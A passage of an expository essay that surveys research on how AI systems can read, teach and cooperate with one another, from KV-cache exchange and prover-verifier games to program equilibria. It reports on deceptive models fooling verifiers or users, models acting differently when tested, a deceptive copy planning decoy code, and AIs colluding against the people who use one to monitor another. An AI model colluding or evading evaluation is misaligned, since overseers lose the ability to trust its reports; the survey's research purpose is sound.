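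The method works on at least one other company's model. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a new word for short answers on Mistral 7B by adjusting only 4,096 numbers, and the mean answer fell from 303 words to 53. The synonyms Mistral gave for the word, such as "brief" and "succinct", would make sense to anyone. For another new word, which requested answers suitable for children, the model sometimes made up terms like "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word itself. They didn't test whether the invented terms have any effect when used in place of the new word.

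### Exchange without words

Models can also pass information to one another without words. As a language model processes a text, each layer stores lists of numbers called keys and values for every token. To produce the next token, the model uses the keys to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token's values. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, so the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token.

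In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a trained network converts one model's cache into the format of another's and merges the two, and the second model answers from the merged cache. Average accuracy was 6.4% to 14.2% higher than that of the individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text. The exchange was also 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text, on average. Both models have to read the same input, which is a serious restriction when agents work on different parts of a task. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) removes this restriction by condensing the sender's cache into a fixed-size summary.

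Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a learned conversion, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). *Think Before You Speak* (2026) tests whether the conversion is always necessary by inserting caches from Qwen3-8B straight into Qwen3-4B and vice versa. This is possible because the caches have the same shape, but their values might not mean the same thing in both models. Similarly, the small network and its reordered equivalent could accept each other's three hidden values, but for (5, 2) each would compute the wrong output from them.

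A cache exchange succeeds by Weller's measure, since the receiver performs better after getting information from the sender. But the receiver gets better at answering questions about the input, and these accuracy figures don't show whether it can predict how the sender would behave with a different input or changed weights. The sender's internals help the receiver as a colleague's rough notes might, but they explain nothing about the sender. Weller's measure would pick out explanations only if the task were about the sender.

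Neither model explains itself, whether the two communicate through text or a cache, but a human supervisor can at least read the text. To interpret a cache, the supervisor first needs something like an activation oracle, whose output is uncertain.

### From machine students to grandmasters

People also seem able to learn some of the knowledge that one machine can pass to another. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they require that another agent can learn it from a teacher and use it to solve a task.

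To find candidates, they used the search that AlphaZero performs before each move, which compares many possible continuations. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and some that it considered worse, and assumed that some concept accounted for the preference. They represented the concept by a vector v with as few large entries as possible, subject to a condition:

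```
v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻   at every step compared
```

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are AlphaZero's activations in the preferred and inferior continuations. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred continuation as in the inferior one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to avoid finding elementary concepts.

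Many of these vectors captured something familiar or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher less than 20% of the time. They trained the student on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked how often it agreed with the teacher on other positions of the same kind. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. When the teaching worked, 50 passes through a small set of examples achieved what would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training.

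The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if its vector could consistently be approximated better by combining activations from AlphaZero's games than by combining those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates. A concept can pass this test because the relevant positions seldom arise in human games, even if a strong player would recognise the idea immediately.

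Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and tried again. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare an attack on the other side of the board. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The players could generalise from the examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words.

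Four people are a very small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with unusual positions. The study also doesn't establish that people can learn the concepts another network can learn. To find out, someone would have to try teaching grandmasters some of the concepts that failed the first filter. The student network was also an earlier version of the teacher, and Li and colleagues' experiments showed how much easier it is for closely related networks to use each other's internals.

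It is also hard to tell whether the players learned about AlphaZero or about chess. A player who gets better at chess will agree with AlphaZero more often simply because its moves are good. Agreeing with it in positions where it goes wrong would be better evidence that a player had understood the program. Still, the results are encouraging for anyone worried about what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, because experts seem to have been able to learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

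### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether training a model to write solutions that a small model can check more easily also makes them easier for people to check. They call this ease of checking legibility and distinguish it from explainability. An explanation describes how a model reasoned, whether the reasoning was right or wrong, whereas a legible solution lets the recipient verify the answer regardless of how the model found it. They note that either is possible without the other. A model could, for example, guess an answer and then write a clear proof of it.

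Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school arithmetic problems, using an existing dataset and about 100,000 added synthetic problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem several times and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than the model's original ones.

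The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Before each problem, the prover is told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and a sneaky one should write an incorrect solution that it accepts. The verifier gives each solution a score, and the reward in the most successful version was:

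```
score above average, correctness fits the role:          + (score − average)
score above average, correctness does not fit the role:  − (score − average)
score at or below average:                               − 1
```

If a correct solution scores 0.8 above the average, the prover receives a reward of 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones.

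Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In a late round, the error could be a single sentence of the problem turned into the wrong equation. The helpful prover became more accurate, and by the end it solved many more problems than the original model, while contractors could judge its solutions just as well. It still solved fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

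The game worked when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of its computing power in training. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, performance was strong but the solutions were still hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both failures, but they suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

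The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The two human results could both be explained by training simply making all solutions more convincing. Contractors would then accept more solutions, so they would be right more often about a prover that is usually correct and wrong more often about one that is usually incorrect. The researchers addressed this possibility for the verifier by testing it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and it did improve.

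If the transfer to people is real, the sneaky prover may help explain why it happened here but not with "lack", which seems to mean brevity only to machines. In Hewitt's experiment, nothing discouraged Gemma from using an association that people don't share. In the prover-verifier game, the sneaky prover can exploit any quirk that makes the verifier accept a solution, just as the helpful one can. Once it does, the next verifier learns to ignore that quirk, so the verifier's judgment should depend more on whether the steps are correct. It probably also helped that both models had trained on human-written proofs and calculations, and that the prover lost reward for moving too far from its original style. It would be risky to expect the same transfer in a field where people have written nothing for the models to start from.

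### Inspecting a model or being taught by it

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should teach people how the models behave. A teacher who notices what a student has misunderstood can do better than a fixed set of examples. They call the usual approach, in which researchers study a model's internal parts, inspective interpretability. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with the user, keeps track of what the user knows, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. For example, a chess program might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and choose puzzles to help with that.

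Kim and colleagues propose to test this by prediction. After the conversation, the user sees new examples and predicts whether some property holds, such as whether the model would refuse a request or rate an answer as good. The tester compares these predictions with what the model does. Where nobody can look up the right answer, Kim and colleagues would instead measure performance on a task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

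They concede that this depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could mislead its user, and they consider inspection better for safety-critical work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. The prediction test wouldn't necessarily expose the deception, because a model that behaves oddly only in rare circumstances could teach a user to predict its behavior the rest of the time.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and look for contradictions between its answers and what the intervention reveals. This might catch some lies. But they also say that models generally don't know why they behave as they do, so an honest model would also contradict the evidence fairly often. Researchers would need another way to tell deception from ignorance.

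Because studies with people are slow and expensive, they recommend using language models as stand-ins for users while developing these methods. "Lack" shows the danger. If a model playing the student responds to a word or an example that means nothing to a person, the developers will mistake a lesson that works only on machines for a good one. Checking a sample of the lessons on real people would show how often this happens.

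Such conversations can also go in both directions. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) defines intelligibility by the messages two agents exchange. Each agent sends a prediction with an explanation, and the other ratifies the message, refutes it, revises its own view to agree, or rejects it. The session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents.

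In one case study by Baskar and colleagues, a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays that might show Covid-19. The paper counts 17 explanations as ratified, 11 as refuted and 2 as rejected, and treats only the 17 as intelligible. This seems too strict. In one refutation, the radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which nobody could say without having understood the explanation. Baskar and colleagues start from the principle that an explanation is intelligible to anyone who refutes it. They drop refutation from their definition because one can't tell from the label alone whether the recipient understood the message and disagreed or couldn't follow it.

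In another case, researchers in drug design gave neural networks chemists' knowledge about structures such as rings and functional groups. With this knowledge, one type of network made better predictions on 71 of 73 datasets, and another type on 63. Baskar and colleagues count each improvement as a revision, and therefore count the chemists' explanations as intelligible to the networks. But chemists could not understand the resulting models.

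This is a low bar for calling the chemists' knowledge "intelligible" to the networks, because almost any learner does better with more informative inputs, as the linear observer did when it received the answer as an extra feature. The definition also assumes that the two agents already agree on when two explanations match. Two language models might agree that "a lack answer" and "a short answer" are the same request, but a person would probably reject the match.

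## What one AI must be able to read in another to cooperate with it

An AI that has to decide whether to cooperate with another AI needs some way to predict what the other will do. The standard model of this problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
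|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always scores more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they play only once, neither can reward or punish the other later.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. It builds on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. Researchers have found several kinds of program that cooperate in equilibrium, and these differ greatly in how much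 they must find out about the other program.

### Comparing the code

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one player submits it, the other gets at most 1, because the texts don't match and Tennenholtz's program defects.

The program has to compare two texts and doesn't have to understand either. It is therefore very easily put off. Suppose both players' programs also contain the small network that returns the larger of two numbers, stored as a list of nine weights. One player lists the hidden units in the order h1, h2, h3 and the other in the order h3, h1, h2:

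```
first player:    1, −1,  0,  1,  0, −1,  1,  1, −1
second player:   0, −1,  1, −1,  0,  1, −1,  1,  1
```

The two networks compute the same function, but their texts differ in the first entry, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. An added comment would have the same effect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A slightly better program could sort and rescale the hidden units before comparing them. It would accept the reordered network but still reject the version that starts from a instead of b, even though that version also always returns the larger number.

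### Running the other program

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop with a small probability ε of cooperating straight away:

```
with probability ε:   cooperate
otherwise:            run the other program against this one, and copy its choice
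```

When two copies of this program meet, each run ends the chain with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, the average chain has 20 runs. The last run cooperates, the run before it copies that choice, and so on back to the first, so both programs always cooperate.

A player gains nothing by submitting a different program. One that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 1 in the rest, averaging 1.2. One that cooperates at random half the time would average about 2.34. Both scores are below the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

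Oesterheld's program still works if the other program's hidden units are reordered, because reordering them doesn't change what the other program does. Oesterheld's program needs enough computing power for the nested runs, but it doesn't need an explanation of why the other program cooperates.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

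It is not obvious what two copies of DUPOC do. Each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, and the other is waiting for a proof about the first. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect. In fact they cooperate if k is large enough. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and goes roughly like this:

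1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a short enough proof, both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S has such a proof. Then the programs can also prove that they both cooperate, since that follows from S and the fact that S has a proof.
3. Each program cooperates once it has a proof that the other will. So if S has a proof, both cooperate. This is what S claims, so S is true, and the argument so far is a proof of it.
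4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Two programs can cooperate without having the same code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) described proof-based programs that do this, though Critch and colleagues note that those programs need unlimited time and memory. Proof-based programs can also cooperate with simulating ones, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), so the players don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

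The outcome can be unclear even when all the code is available. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because the same kind of argument gives them a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two play each other, but they couldn't prove it.

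Four years later, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved it for their own proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because no program can exploit DUPOC. So both fail, and each program takes its default action. Apart from the proof search, each program is only a few lines long.

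| The program cooperates if | What it does with the other program's code | Does it accept the reordered network? |
|---|---|---|
| The other program is an exact copy | Compares the text | No |
| The other program cooperates when run | Runs it | Yes |
| It can prove that the other program cooperates | Derives a statement about its behaviour | Yes, if the proof is short enough |

None of the three needs an explanation from the other side, but an explanation could save the third, DUPOC, a great deal of work. DUPOC tries every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes far too long to be practical. Critch and colleagues note that the search would end in a fraction of a second if the right proof came first. The other player could presumably supply that proof, and DUPOC could check it regardless of who wrote it. Critch and colleagues also note that DUPOC rewards only cooperation it can verify.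 A program with code too tangled to analyse gains nothing by cooperating, so its designer has a reason to make it easier to read.

### From programs to neural networks

The weights of a neural network are a file that another program can compare, run or try to prove things about. Comparing them is the easiest. Companies run many copies of the same model, and two copies could check that their weights match. But a language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the software around it. One copy might be prompted to cooperate and the other to deceive, so they would have to compare their prompts and software too.

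Simulation looks more promising than proof for large networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, turn to simulation partly because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output. The proof about the small network took only a few lines, but the Alignment Research Center couldn't fully account for a network with 432 weights. The hardness results for circuits also suggest that no efficient method works for every network.

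But predicting a network's choice by running it requires the input it will receive in the actual game. In a program game, this input includes the other player's code, and a model with a trillion weights doesn't fit into another model's prompt. Two AIs would probably have to test each other on descriptions of the situation instead. A network that could distinguish the test from the real game could cooperate in the test and defect in the game. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same problem for any test of a program's behaviour, and connect it to the worry that AI models recognise when someone is evaluating them.

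### Whether advanced AIs would be transparent to each other

There are decent reasons to expect AIs to be more transparent to each other than people are. Software can be copied exactly and handed over, and a recipient with enough hardware can run it as often as it likes. Critch and colleagues think software agents are increasingly able to see each other's internal programming. AIs and their owners would also benefit from transparency, since two players in a prisoner's dilemma who can verify each other's cooperation get 3 points each instead of 1.

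Duclaux and colleagues tested whether cooperative programs would spread when their code is visible. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended up fully cooperative, and in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found, each player chose DUPOC at least one time in nine. This is good evidence that transparency can favour cooperation, but the simulation assumed transparency, so it gives no evidence that AIs will become transparent. Eight short programs are also a very small sample of possible agents.

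One objection is that an AI may be unable to work out another's intentions from its weights. This hardly matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where correctly predicting one choice is enough, but it matters more for an agreement that has to last. If two AIs agree to share a power supply for ten years, neither can simulate every situation that will arise, so each would want to know whether the other aims to keep the agreement or only to look as if it does. Current tools are poor at answering this kind of question. Activation oracles often miss what they are asked to find, and tools that read internals helped Anthropic's auditing agents mainly with the easier targets.

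An AI may also not know whether the weights it sees are the ones the other side is using, which seems a more serious problem. Even a perfect understanding of those weights would not help if the other side were running a different network. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both defect, because a player whose counterpart is going to cooperate could get 5 instead of 3 by swapping in a program that looks the same but defects.

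Tennenholtz's game avoids the problem because the players hand their programs to a computer that runs exactly what it received. Two AIs on separate machines would need something similar, such as a neutral computer or hardware that both trust to report which weights it is running. They would also have to repeat the check whenever either side trained its model further.

### Making do with less than full access

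A program may not need to see all of another program's code to cooperate with it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program receives only one number, measuring how similar the two programs are.

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates only if the measured difference is below 0.1. The programs are identical, so the difference is 0 and both cooperate. A player who switches to a program that always defects should cause the number to rise and the other program to defect. If the measurement misses such a switch with probability m, the player who switches gets:

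```
5 × m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 + 4m
```

This is less than 3 whenever m is below one half. With these payoffs, a rather unreliable score is enough, provided it never rates identical programs as different.

An AI using a score based on raw weights would reject the harmless reordering of the small network's units and might well accept the copy with one wrong sign. Comparing behaviour avoids both errors, but only in the situations tested.

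Duclaux and colleagues varied how much their eight programs could find out about each other. Each program received a signal that gave a probability for every program it might be facing. It cooperated if the total probability of the programs it would normally cooperate with reached a threshold called caution. Transparency was the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removed. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, 14% transparency was enough, while programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

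The exact figures mean little outside this experiment, because the programs chose among eight known possibilities, whereas a real AI has no such list, and the single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the length of certain proofs. But the general pattern matters for people who use one AI to check another's work. If each AI has an incentive to report the other but both do better if neither does, their cooperation is collusion against the people supervising them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that people who design these systems control how much the AIs can learn about each other.

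Full access can also reveal too much. Suppose one AI is buying something for an owner who would pay up to 100, and another is selling it for an owner who would accept as little as 60. If the buyer's AI reveals its limit first, the seller's AI can ask for 99. If both bluff, they may fail to agree, although a deal would create 40 to share. Conditional disclosure can avoid both problems. Each program reveals its limit only if it can verify that the other will do the same and will then accept the midpoint, 80, as the price. The rest of each program can stay private, but the part that handles the disclosed number has to be readable, and each side needs some assurance that the number is true.

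### Language models that read each other's programs

An AI can also write a short program to play for it, so the other AI doesn't need to read its weights. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read and write such programs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as above.

For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner collected 239 Python programs, averaging 76 lines each. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To see whether the models relied on helpful names, they first removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names, then replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the models could reason before answering.

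| Model | Original code | Comments and strategy names removed | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The best models lost only a few points when the names became meaningless, so they must have largely followed the logic of the code. The smaller models lost about ten points or more. Programs that make random choices were harder for the models to predict.

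The question is fairly narrow, since a program that always cooperates and one that retaliates after a defection both count as cooperative. The difference is crucial to anyone thinking of exploiting them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found the right answers by running the programs, so a player in this position would do better to simulate the other program than to read it. Reading is more useful when simulation takes too much computation or when the two programs would otherwise simulate each other endlessly.

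In the second part, copies of one model, Kimi K2, wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent two points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their score, some to maximise it cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent where it helped. Each pairing lasted ten stages. Before each new stage, the models could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. During play, each program also received the other's current code.

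The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still reacted to what they had read. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of the new programs written after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves and don't need its code. So repetition may explain the cooperation in this game better than transparency does.

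The deceptive copies did not substantially outscore their opponents and exploited the cooperative copies only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations of the three types, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the coin game, the copies that maximised their score took over. All three types had the same weights, so matching weights alone would be a poor reason to cooperate.

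One deceptive copy planned to disguise a program that looked one move ahead. It proposed a decoy function named `naive_greedy_move` and comments describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program contained neither and did not hide its search through possible moves. But a better-executed version of the plan might have worked. The reading test covered meaningless names, and deliberately misleading names could be harder for a model to ignore.

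Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 copies to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the copies coordinate. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so it isn't clear how much comparing code contributed to the cooperation.

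In all these experiments, the models read source code, not weights. A 76-line Python program has variables, conditions and a structure that somebody chose, and most of this remains even when the names are meaningless, whereas a trained network has nothing comparable. The short programs bind the models only within the game, because the experimenters run whatever code the models submit. Outside the game, a model could hand over a readable program and still act differently unless something forced it to follow the program. Duclaux and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability tools to help AIs reason about each other's networks directly, but say that a gap remains between their small programs and large language models.
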